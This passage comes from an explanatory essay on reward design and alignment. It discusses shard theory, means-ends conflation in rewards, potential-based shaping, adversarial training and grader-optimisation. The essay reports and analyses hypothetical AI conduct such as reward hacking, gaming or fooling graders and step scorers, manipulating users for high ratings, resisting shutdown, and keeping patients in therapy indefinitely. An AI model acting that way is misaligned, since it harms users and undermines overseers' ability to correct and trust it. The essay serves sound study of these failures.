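Turner accepted that reward could become a goal, but he expected it to be a weak one, because a system would form other values before it had any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how reward could still become a goal. A highly capable system with a strong drive to explore learns that it is in training and becomes curious about setting its reward to a high value. It is powerful enough to try, and its curiosity crowds out the thought that doing so would change its goals. These conditions would all have to occur together, but none is far-fetched.

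By late 2025 Turner thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had in 2022, when he was imagining robots that start with no knowledge of reward. Language models learn about reward, and about AIs that seek it, from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. The models may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and act it out. In the table above, the program had a one-in-a-billion chance of seizing the recorder. If the stereotype raised this to one in 1,000, the average push toward seizing it would be about 1, half as strong as the push toward telling a joke. That push would also grow each time the program seized the recorder.

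He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. He says he would be proved wrong if, after standard training, a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in varied situations, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Testing for this may be hard, because a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might only be trying to do well.

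Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He says nearly all the "reward hacking" seen in language models is of this kind, and so doesn't refute his essay. One reply accepts the distinction but warns that a system determined to complete the task by any means could be dangerous for similar reasons. Specification gaming is also a problem for someone who wants happier users. A companion program that pesters its users until they tick "very happy" leaves them no better off, even though it isn't a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

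### How much people can tell us

Shard theory relies heavily on evidence from people. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Pope tentatively guessed that human learning within a lifetime provides 60% of the evidence about how a system's goals relate to what its training rewards. The paper supports the call for more researchers to study how people get their values, but predicts that theory and targeted experiments on AI will become much more important. It adds that evolution may have given the brain useful biases that would be hard to reproduce in a machine, so an AI that gets rewards much like a child's might still learn different values.

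The account of how people form values also has gaps. The 2022 overview acknowledges that people seem to get better at credit assignment with age. Someone can realise at forty that they treated a friend badly at twenty, and change as a result without any new reward or punishment, which the crude circuits that release reward shouldn't be able to produce.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) argues that shard theory resembles psychologists' accounts of conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people learn to value. These influences could make values depend less on the particular situations in which someone received a reward. Byrnes's moon fan, won over by a role model's praise, is a good example. Another commenter thinks people learn most of their values through language, with innate drives to ground them. If that is right, the text a language model is trained on before its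 first reward may shape its idea of friendship more than any rewards based on smiles.

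## The case for keeping means and ends apart

Turner's method relies on a system learning to value the steps that lead to reward. This is easy to confuse with rewarding the steps themselves, which can have very different results. Suppose the designer of the three-step evening tries to speed up learning by giving the invitation's learned value, 8.1, as a reward for every invitation, on top of the 10 for laughter.

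The agent can now keep inviting the friend instead of going on to talk, and under the new reward it does best by inviting forever and never telling the joke. With a discount of 0.9, inviting forever is worth 8.1/(1 − 0.9) = 81. Going through with the evening is worth 16.2, with 8.1 from the invitation and 8.1 from the laughter two steps later. Even if a new evening could start right after the joke, an endless series of evenings would be worth only about 60.

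An agent that has learned only the value of 8.1 has no reason to invite again. A second invitation brings no reward and delays the laughter by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, while going on to talk is worth 8.1.

Van Roy (2025) makes the same distinction with chess in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. A designer can give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Players protect their queen only because it helps them win, and a program can learn how much a queen helps without any reward for keeping it.

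### Reward with some value mixed in

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding a useful step can do serious harm, even when the reward for the step is small. A designer might hope otherwise, since rewarding a step that people approve of because it leads somewhere good should encourage the system to work the way people would.

They define *conflation* of reward and value with a formula. Let $r$ be the true reward in each state, which expresses what the person wants for its own sake. Let $V_*$ be the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and let $\hat r$ be the reward function that the designer actually uses. Then $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

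$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number $c$, some number $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ only rescale the reward, which doesn't change which behaviour it favours. The important number is $\beta$, the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the designer's reward is nine parts true reward and one part value. At 1, it consists entirely of value.

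Whether a reward conflates means and ends depends on what the person wants for its own sake. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she would rather have ice cream and is looking after her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Happiness raises a similar question. If a designer thinks happiness is pleasure, a reward for time spent with friends is a reward for a means. On the objective goods theory, friendship is part of a good life, so the same reward is for an end and doesn't need correcting.

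### The reunion that never happens

Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. Their true rewards are 0, −1 and a large number $M$, respectively. In each state the agent can stay or move.

For example, a companion program might have a user who would love to see some old friends. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day spent arranging a reunion is tedious and worth −1, and the reunion is worth 20. If the program tries to get the arranging started on an ordinary day, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Once the arranging has started, the program can move on to the reunion the next day or keep the user arranging for another day. After the reunion, ordinary days resume.

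The best policy is always to move on. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, getting started takes 100 ordinary days on average, followed by a day of arranging and a day for the reunion. Each cycle therefore averages 102 days and brings 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a day.

Suppose the designer's reward is right about everything except the arranging, for which it gives 1 instead of −1. Moving on then earns 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while staying with the arranging earns 1 every day. A program that maximises this reward will keep its user arranging a reunion that never takes place. The true reward for this is −1 a day, the lowest any policy can get.

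The result changes if the chance of getting started is 1 in 15. A cycle then lasts only 17 days:

| Daily chance of getting started | Designer's reward per day, moving on | Designer's reward per day, staying | True reward per day, moving on | True reward per day, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 1 in 15 | 1.24 | 1 | 1.12 | −1 |

In the second row, moving on earns more under both rewards, so the mistake does no harm. The two policies tie under the designer's reward when the chance is 1 in 19, because a cycle then takes 21 days and earns a reward of 21. The degree of conflation is about 0.10 in the first row and 0.11 in the second, so it can't explain why only the first fails.

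In an extended version with proofs, Marklund and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the failure. Staying is the best policy under the designer's reward if arranging earns more than an ordinary day and

$$\hat r(\text{arranging}) > \frac{\hat r(\text{ordinary}) + \varepsilon\,\hat r(\text{reunion})}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With a chance of 1 in 100 and a reunion worth 20, the right-hand side is about 0.2, so a reward of 0.25 for each day of arranging would have been enough. The problem starts at a degree of conflation of about 0.06.

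Their first theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, maximising the designer's reward gives the worst possible result if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. How large and how small depends on the degree, so slight conflation can be harmless in a given situation. With the reunion worth 20 and a chance of 1 in 100, for example, a degree of 0.05 does no harm. For small $\varepsilon$ and large $M$, the failure starts at a degree of roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$. For a degree of 0.001 to do harm, the reunion would have to be worth more than 1,000 and the chance of getting started would have to be below 1 in 1,000.

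The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that two features make other situations vulnerable too. The first is that the agent can't often return to high-reward states. The second is that some states seem likely to lead to high reward and are easy to return to or remain in, but are themselves much worse than average. I think many of the things that make people happy fit this description. People can't finish a degree or recover from an illness every week, but they can prepare for an exam or talk about getting better indefinitely.

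### How people's choices put value into the reward

Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps on purpose, which is called *reward shaping*, because an agent learns faster with some reward along the way than if it has to reach the final goal by chance. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists often explain desires for food and play in a similar way, since these desires seem to be built in although they are only indirectly related to passing on genes.

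But learning the reward from people's judgements can also conflate means with ends. Someone comparing two short clips of an AI at work will think about what is likely to happen next, whereas a standard method for learning rewards assumes that their choice depends only on the rewards within each clip.

Suppose two one-step clips begin in the same state, and one ends in a state whose value is 1 higher. Under the usual formula for noisy choices, a person who takes the future into account picks that clip about 73% of the time. A learner that assumes people ignore the future can fit this rate only by assigning the end state a reward that is 1 higher. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of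 reward and value.

In the reunion example, conflation of degree 1 is harmful even when the chance of getting started is 1 in 15. If an ordinary day earns 0, the learned reward for a day of arranging is about 16.8, while moving on earns an average of about 2.1 a day.

The proof requires a person whose choices reflect the true value of every state, and no one is that well informed. Real raters would put their own mistaken expectations into the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues also think their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice, although they expect anticipation of the future to heavily influence learned rewards.

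They describe how this might affect an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may feel driven to wash their hands or check locks over and over. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers the urge and holds off acting on it, perhaps for a minute at first and longer later. Suppose developers have people choose between transcripts of human therapists' sessions, and learn a reward from those choices. Someone who knows the treatment will favour a transcript in which the patient holds off for a minute, because it is a good sign. The learned reward may then assign value to that minute for its own sake. Since a cured patient stops coming and the system then earns no more reward, a system that maximises reward might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

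This hypothetical case requires a system that collects reward across many sessions. If the developers scored each session separately, the system would gain nothing from the patient's return, though it might still choose exercises that look promising over ones that work. Marklund and colleagues accept that a responsible provider would notice the endless one-minute exercises and correct them. They worry that the system would then find another step to repeat, which would need another correction.

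Rewarding means as well as ends could also lead an AI to resist being switched off, though not for the usual reason. The usual argument is that a system needs to keep running to achieve its other goals. In this case, the person wants the system to shut down, but the learned reward also includes a reward for each step toward shutting down, so the system may stay on to keep taking those steps.

### A ladder, a bicycle and a boat

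Real systems have got stuck this way, although none of them harmed anyone. The example closest to the theory comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play Atari games using rewards learned from people's judgements. In one game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key that is needed to finish the level. According to Marklund and colleagues, the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows that the learned reward was high as the agent went up the ladder.

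The ladder has both features from the theory. The agent can finish the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can stay on the top rung indefinitely. This is one agent in one game, though, and the researchers didn't measure the degree of conflation. In another game from the same study, *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward may also have rewarded near misses as successes, which would be a separate fault.

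In the two other well-known cases, the designers wrote the rewards by hand. A boat in a racing game got reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap, as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark reported in 2016.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. So it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it was heading toward the goal.

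Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to a row of positions. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. The agent can always earn more by making another round trip before going to the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back corrects this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

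### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general method, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising it is. When the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

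to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount. The agent gains when it enters a promising state and gives the gain back when it leaves.

Over a whole sequence of states, nearly all these additions cancel. If an agent goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ to $s_2$, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second adds $\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, which is discounted to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$ because it comes one step later. When the two are summed, the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That depends only on where the agent started, so it can't make one way of acting better than another.

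Suppose the designer of the three-step evening uses the learned values as potentials, so that the invitation has 8.1, the talk 9 and the joke 10. Going from the invitation to the talk adds 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. A second invitation adds 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. These are the discounted totals under three ways of rewarding the agent:

| What earns reward | Going through with the evening | Inviting forever |
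|---|---|---|
| Laughter only | 8.1 | 0 |
| Laughter, plus 8.1 for each invitation | 16.2 | 81 |
| Laughter, plus changes in potential | 0 | −8.1 |

Both totals in the last row are 8.1 lower than in the first, so going through with the evening is better by the same amount in each. But under the third scheme the agent doesn't have to wait for laughter that never comes to learn of its mistake, because it loses 0.81 as soon as it repeats the invitation.

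If the potentials are poor guesses, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy remains the best. Klassen points out that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, which is reassuring because training rarely finds the best one. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward has this guarantee.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. This explains why the method is safe. A designer who knows that invitations tend to lead to good evenings could therefore start the invitation's value at 8.1 and leave the reward alone. The agent would correct that estimate if it was wrong, but it would have no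 reason to correct a reward.

Mistakes don't cancel if people skip the potentials and score each action directly by how much worse it is than the best one available. With perfect scores, the best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. In the evening example, the scores match the last row of the table, with 0 for going on to talk and −0.81 for a second invitation. If someone's score for the second invitation is too high by 1, it becomes +0.19, and inviting forever is worth 1.9, against 0 for going through with the evening. According to Marklund and colleagues, Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned scores were only approximately right.

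For a designer who wants to make people happy, the larger limitation is that shaping doesn't change the original reward. If that reward is for laughter, and laughter is a poor proxy for happiness, the agent will still pursue laughter and may learn to do so sooner.

### Learning ends from choices about means

If the designer has to learn the reward from people's choices, another remedy is to stop assuming that people ignore the future. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score each clip by the rewards in it plus the value the person places on where it ends:

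$$\text{score} = r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

The larger the difference between two clips' scores, the more likely the person is to pick the higher-scoring clip. The learner fits both $r$ and $V$ to these choices, then gives the agent only $r$. If someone prefers the clip that ends at the top of the ladder because it is close to the key, the learner can attribute that preference to $V$.

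The method doesn't need the person's beliefs to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy tested it on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and therefore liked clips that ended in any of the corners. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

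That is a lot of choices for 25 squares, although Marklund and Van Roy deliberately made this test harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same place. When two clips end in the same place, the values cancel and only the rewards can explain the choice. Learning was faster with such pairs, especially when the simulated person cared a lot about the future. Comparable pairs would be hard to find for a companion program, because its designers would need two conversations that left the user's life in the same condition, so that the rater could judge only which was better to experience.

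The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumed. If people ignore the future, the method still works, because the learner can set $V$ to zero. But the method can fail if people judge each action by how close it comes to the best one and are also mistaken about how the world works. This is a realistic worry, since Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people training an agent often give feedback on the quality of its actions. Marklund and colleagues think that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and their reunion-like example shows that even a slightly incomplete separation can matter.

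Van Roy's lecture notes suggest that a system should keep asking people what they want. In his version of the King Midas story, a genie grants the king's wish that everything he touches turn to gold. A more careful genie could have first asked whether he meant food as well. Asking would have taken little effort and saved the king's daughter, but the genie would ask only if it were unsure enough about what the king meant.

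### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Developers face the same choice about what to reward when language models write out many steps of reasoning before they answer. They can reward only the final answer, or they can also train a second model to score each step. Step scores help with credit assignment because they make it easier to tell which part of a long solution went wrong.

Suppose the scoring model estimates the chance that a solution will end with the right answer. Over five steps of a maths problem, its estimates rise from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the developers add up these scores and give 1 for the right answer, the solution earns 4.2. A model that restates its last step twenty times earns another 18, because the scoring model still puts the chance of success at 0.9 each time. The model can therefore keep earning reward without making progress. A limit on length would cap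 the extra reward, but the model would still have an incentive to repeat steps.

The developers could instead use the estimates as potentials and reward only the change from one step to the next. Restating a step then earns nothing. If the estimate was 0.2 before the model began, a correct solution earns 0.8 in total and an incorrect one earns −0.2, however many steps each takes.

This also gives some protection against a model that learns to fool the scorer. The model might raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.9 with convincing nonsense and gain 0.7. When the answer turns out to be wrong, it loses the whole 0.9 and finishes at −0.2, the same as any other failed attempt. The protection depends on somebody checking the answer. Conversations with a companion program rarely end with a check on whether the user's life improved. If the developers use the last estimate as the outcome, the program keeps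 its 0.7 for a conversation that only looked as if it would help.

What the developers want for its own sake also matters in maths. If they want only right answers, sound reasoning is a means, and rewarding it directly risks conflating means and ends. But if they also want people to be able to follow and check the argument, sound reasoning is part of the goal and should have its own reward, because otherwise a lucky guess would score as well as a proof.

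### Maximised rewards and acquired values

In a talk on their paper, Infanger, Marklund and Van Roy (2025) describe the process that concerns them, in which developers write a reward function or learn one from people's preferences, train a system on it by reinforcement learning, and then deploy it. The theorem is about the policy that earns the most reward under that function. It doesn't show that training will find that policy.

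Turner doubts that training finds the top-scoring behaviour, mainly because a system may never try it. That reason is weaker here. In the reunion example, the program has only two actions, and staying earns reward the first time the program tries it. The agent on the ladder found the equivalent behaviour through ordinary training.

The theorem has much less bearing on the values a system acquires when its training rewards only the outcome. Shard theory predicts that such a system will come to care about steps such as seeing a friend, but training does not reward it for repeating them.

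The system itself could still conflate reward and value, much as a careless designer does. If the system in Byrnes's modified plan treated its stored value for recharging as an amount to collect, it might prefer a lifetime of charging to any act of help. Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives no estimate of how likely a system is to make this mistake. It would do so only if it searched for whatever its own values score highest, rather than acting on each value when the occasion arises.

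## Does a trained system search for whatever its representation scores highest?

An agent that searches widely for whatever its values score highest will tend to find things that its values overrate, like the widgets in the raffle. This also matters for Byrnes's proposal, because his system rates its own plans by how well they match a concept of flourishing. Turner thinks an intelligent agent can have values and make plans without such a search, and his main evidence is that people do so.

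### The brother who cares imperfectly

In an August 2022 essay, later posted on his website, TurnTrout, Turner argues against the claim that hard optimisation destroys everything a person wants if the optimiser has even a slightly wrong idea of what that is. Turner's brother cares about him in an ordinary human way, so he presumably has a slightly wrong idea of what Turner wants. Turner still thinks that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would contain a lot that Turner values, though it might be bad for other reasons. So either his brother's care is perfect, his brother's rule would destroy everything Turner wants, or the claim is wrong.

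Turner then swaps the roles and supposes that he himself lives for a very long time and slowly becomes far more intelligent. If the claim were right, the small errors in his concern for his brother would grow until he brought about a future that his brother deeply regretted. Turner says that he can imagine the choices that would lead to that future, but that he wouldn't make them.

Much of the essay is an imaginary conversation with Yudkowsky, and Turner doesn't claim that the real Yudkowsky would endorse the lines. The imaginary Yudkowsky answers that evolution built concern for relatives into people over many generations, and that an AI will have no such history. Turner replies that this explains how people got the mechanism but not why it works.

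Introspection is weak evidence here, because Turner can only imagine choices his present mind can understand, while the claim concerns options that a much greater intelligence would discover. He later called the essay's presentation "somewhat confused" and added that people may find it hard to become more intelligent without changing their values. Joe Carlsmith is more cautious about what the human case shows. In an essay on whether AI motives might be too alien to be safe, he writes that the usual arguments for the fragility of value also apply to small differences between two people. Anyone who doubts that such small differences matter would need to explain why AI is different, and one answer is that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other. If small differences do matter, there is reason to worry about powerful people as well.

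Turner concedes that if he rated a trillion plans for improving himself and carried out the highest-rated one, he might do worse than if he did nothing, because such a search favours plans that merely look good to him. He knows this, so he wouldn't choose a plan that way.

### Wanting a good outcome and wanting a high evaluation

Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, illustrate the alternative with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. They call the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child. Evaluation-child chooses

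$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \text{Grader}(p)$$

which means the plan $p$ with the highest grade among all those he can think of. The grader here is his own model of his mother, so he doesn't have to deceive or drug the real one.

At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his model of his mother rates plans slightly higher when they put him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. When he becomes far more intelligent, he may find that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, because he cares about working hard and the plan doesn't involve hard work.

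Value-child also evaluates plans. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner's sequel from the same year, describes the child's first day at school with his new values. His friends are discussing a video game, and he predicts that he will still be thinking about it in maths class. He wants to work hard, so he looks for a way to leave the conversation, asks one friend about a homework problem and starts walking away. He rated this plan highly, but his aim was to pay attention in maths, and the high rating was a side effect. Similarly, a companion program could compare three replies and send the one it expects to help most, without aiming to find the reply it would rate highest.

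Turner and Baker point out that the problem with evaluation-child doesn't depend on how complicated the goal is. A powerful enough actor could also fool a grader of simple tasks, such as moving a strawberry or playing noughts and crosses. They take this as a sign that the problem comes from making an agent pursue evaluations, since otherwise a simpler goal would have made it easier to solve. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent.

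He doesn't claim that value-child is impossible to fool. If someone controlled everything value-child saw and heard and wanted him to be lazy, he would probably arrive at some mistaken plan. But value-child isn't looking for his own mistakes. An agent that can decide what to think about also has a reason to avoid searching for them, because it would otherwise waste effort inventing ways to trick itself and then trying to resist them.

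### The most typical face and the highest-scoring one

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One of her points is that if a network can learn faces from examples, perhaps it can learn human values too. She is responding to early writers on alignment, who worried that an AI would learn almost everything people value but leave out something essential. Image generators easily make photorealistic faces, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on errors in neural networks, notes that they don't leave out the nostrils.

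A critic replied that he would be impressed when the most facelike image according to a network looked human. His opponents answered that it already does. One kind of generator turns random numbers into a face, and setting every number to zero, its most typical value, gives an ordinary-looking person. The critic's supporters were instead thinking of a program that adjusts an image to get the highest possible face score from a classifier that tells faces from other things. They expected the result to be grotesque, like pictures that earlier programs made by maximising a classifier's output, though one admitted he hadn't tried it.

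Both sides can be right, because they are maximising different quantities. For an image $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid \text{face}) \propto p(\text{face} \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The left side is how typical the image is among faces, which is roughly what a generator learns. The first term on the right is the classifier's score, and the second is how common the image is among all images. Suppose an ordinary portrait has a score of 0.99 and a frequency of one in a million, while a strange pattern of eyes and teeth has a score of 0.9999 and a frequency of one in a trillion. The portrait is about a million times more typical among faces, but the pattern has the higher score. The classifier was trained on ordinary images, so its training didn't correct its scores for patterns like this one.

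Some generators combine the two terms and let the user give the classifier more weight by raising its score to a power. In this example, the pattern would have the higher combined score once the power passed about 1,400. One of Grace's defenders says that planning programs built on the same principle behave similarly, and that their plans score higher but become less realistic as the weight increases.

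An agent that makes plans can resemble either procedure. A companion program that writes what a kind friend would typically write is like the face generator, and it will probably be about as helpful as a typical kind friend. If its developers want the reply that will do the user the most good, they need a way to rank replies, and the program starts to resemble the search for the highest score. Most planners would do some of both, proposing plans based on experience and then rating them.

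The comparison with faces is most reassuring when the data already contains good plans. Generators are trained on huge numbers of faces, but there are no examples of a world in which no one is lonely. The critic's side predicted that a generator never trained on faces would make nightmarish ones if a classifier pushed it toward them. A planner that has to achieve something new also depends on its ability to judge unfamiliar results, where its judgement has been corrected least.

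### Right ten million times and wrong in most directions

Even extensive testing may not reveal whether a classifier's judgement is sound. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The spheres had many more than three dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes.

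The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Such a network assigns a point to the inner sphere if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 < 1$$

where $x_i$ is the point's position along axis $i$ and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers the network has learned. To classify every point correctly, each $\alpha_i$ must be between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Now suppose there are 500 dimensions, and that half of the $\alpha_i$ are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2. All of them are wrong. But a random point on a sphere in 500 dimensions has its length spread over all the axes, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average $\alpha_i$, which is 0.8. Points on the inner sphere come out near 0.8 and points on the outer sphere near 1.35, and both results are correct. The chance of an error on a random point is less than one in a million billion.

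Anyone looking for an error can find one immediately. The point at distance 1 along any axis with an $\alpha_i$ of 1.2 is on the inner sphere, but its sum is 1.2, so the network assigns it to the outer one. This point is within the range of the training data, but random sampling almost never produces it.

Similarly, a companion program's estimate of its user's happiness might be right in every conversation its developers check and still be wrong about unusual combinations of circumstances that a planner would find. Turner can accept this, because an agent that never looks for such combinations will rarely meet them. The experiment doesn't show how often real estimates of happiness have this problem, since a person would need far fewer than a million examples to notice that every point is at one of two distances.

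### Training the errors away

Developers can look for the errors first. In *adversarial training*, an attacking program changes each training example to make the network fail, and the network learns from the altered version. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote the problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the network with parameters $\theta$ is about an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker picks the change $\delta$, up to a size $\varepsilon$, that makes this error largest, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error. To fool a network trained this way on handwritten digits, the attacker had to make changes that people would recognise, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7.

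Guy Gaziv and colleagues made small changes to photographs that altered the judgements of adversarially trained networks, then showed the images to people for up to 0.8 seconds. People's judgements changed too, although random changes of the same size had no effect. The changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. This is good evidence that the networks' responses to images had become more like people's. People also make errors that an optimiser can find, including the people who would judge whether a user is happy.

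Adversarial training is harder to apply to happiness than to photographs. Developers assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but a small change to someone's week, such as one unanswered phone call, may greatly affect their happiness. Developers also have to specify which changes the attacker may make, which is difficult if the eventual attacker is a planner more capable than they are.

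Yudkowsky predicted in 2018 that no practical amount of computing power would remove these errors. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work with enough network capacity and data, though classifying every altered image correctly would take more of both than classifying most of them. Madry's experiments fit Christiano's view about capacity, because resisting attacks generally took larger networks than ordinary classification did. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests, based on evidence up to 2024, that Christiano may be right.

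It is less clear whether size helps without such training. One reader of that post thought networks rely too much on fine texture and too little on overall shape. Another replied that this weakness disappears in large models and is mostly a feature of one older design. But developers of large models have also tried to correct it, so the improvement may come from their efforts rather than from size. Even a network that judges shape as people do could have other errors for a determined attacker to find.

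### Where the search might come back

Turner's critics think the search he wants to avoid returns in other forms. One points out that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because some process has to generate those plans. Suppose a companion program overestimates how happy its user would be under one possible plan in a million. If it draws five plans at random, it will include one of these in about one decision in 200,000. If it draws ten million, it will almost certainly include one. But a capable planner learns to propose plans that it will rate highly, which may make overrated plans more common among its proposals. If they made up one proposal in 100, a program that considered only five plans would include one about 5% of the time.

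An agent also won't always recognise a plan as a trick. As with Byrnes's paper moon, an agent that judges plans by its current values protects the badly chosen ones too. A program whose concept of happiness includes sedated contentment could put a sedative in its user's tea without fooling itself. Turner and Baker accept that value-child's values matter and could go wrong in other ways, but they treat this as a separate problem, a distinction that may not make much difference to the user.

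The training process can also do the searching. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that oversees it, such as a reward model, if the helper supplies its training signal or if the system understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the system is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the system. If a system uses a certain kind of flattery in one conversation in a million, and raters overrate it, then training on ten million conversations will reward the flattery about ten times and make it more common, even if the system never compares any plans.

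Turner never denied this. His criticism concerns what the trained agent is trying to do, and he accepts the use of a grader in training if the agent comes to care about what the grader is meant to measure. But this reply makes his view less comforting in practice, because a system could learn in training to value flattery and then pursue it as sincerely as value-child pursues hard work.

Competition might also push developers toward wider search. A program that considers a thousand plans will often beat one that considers five, and a system that imitates people may not become much more capable than they are. This pressure should be strongest where developers quickly find out whether a plan worked. A trading firm loses money when its program chooses plans it has overestimated, so the firm has a reason to fix the program. A company that sells a companion program sees subscriptions and ratings,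 so it may benefit from a search that finds better ways to raise them even if its users' lives get no better.

### Motives unlike ours

Carlsmith does not assume that AI systems will learn human concepts accurately. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training produces a mix of strange drives that will lead to disaster once a system is powerful enough. He finds it plausible that training produces such drives but doubts that they alone would lead to disaster.

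Carlsmith compares recognising a cat with creating the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers recognise cats in an odd way, and an attacker can fool them with changes that no person would notice, but they still classify most new photographs correctly. The flaws in their concept of a cat would matter much more if it were used to create the most catlike image. He thinks safety is more like recognition, because a safe AI has to notice when an action would break its instructions or take power from people, and then not do it.

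His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would have kept the AI from seizing power, schmonesty may too, provided the two concepts agree in the situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and both be trustworthy in ordinary life. Honest people also usually treat honesty as a filter. They rule out lying and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

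This should give little reassurance to a designer who wants a system to maximise happiness. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong long-term goal would produce a world with almost nothing people value. He hopes for systems that follow instructions safely. These might include a companion program that helps its user within limits, but not one with a plan for the user's whole life.

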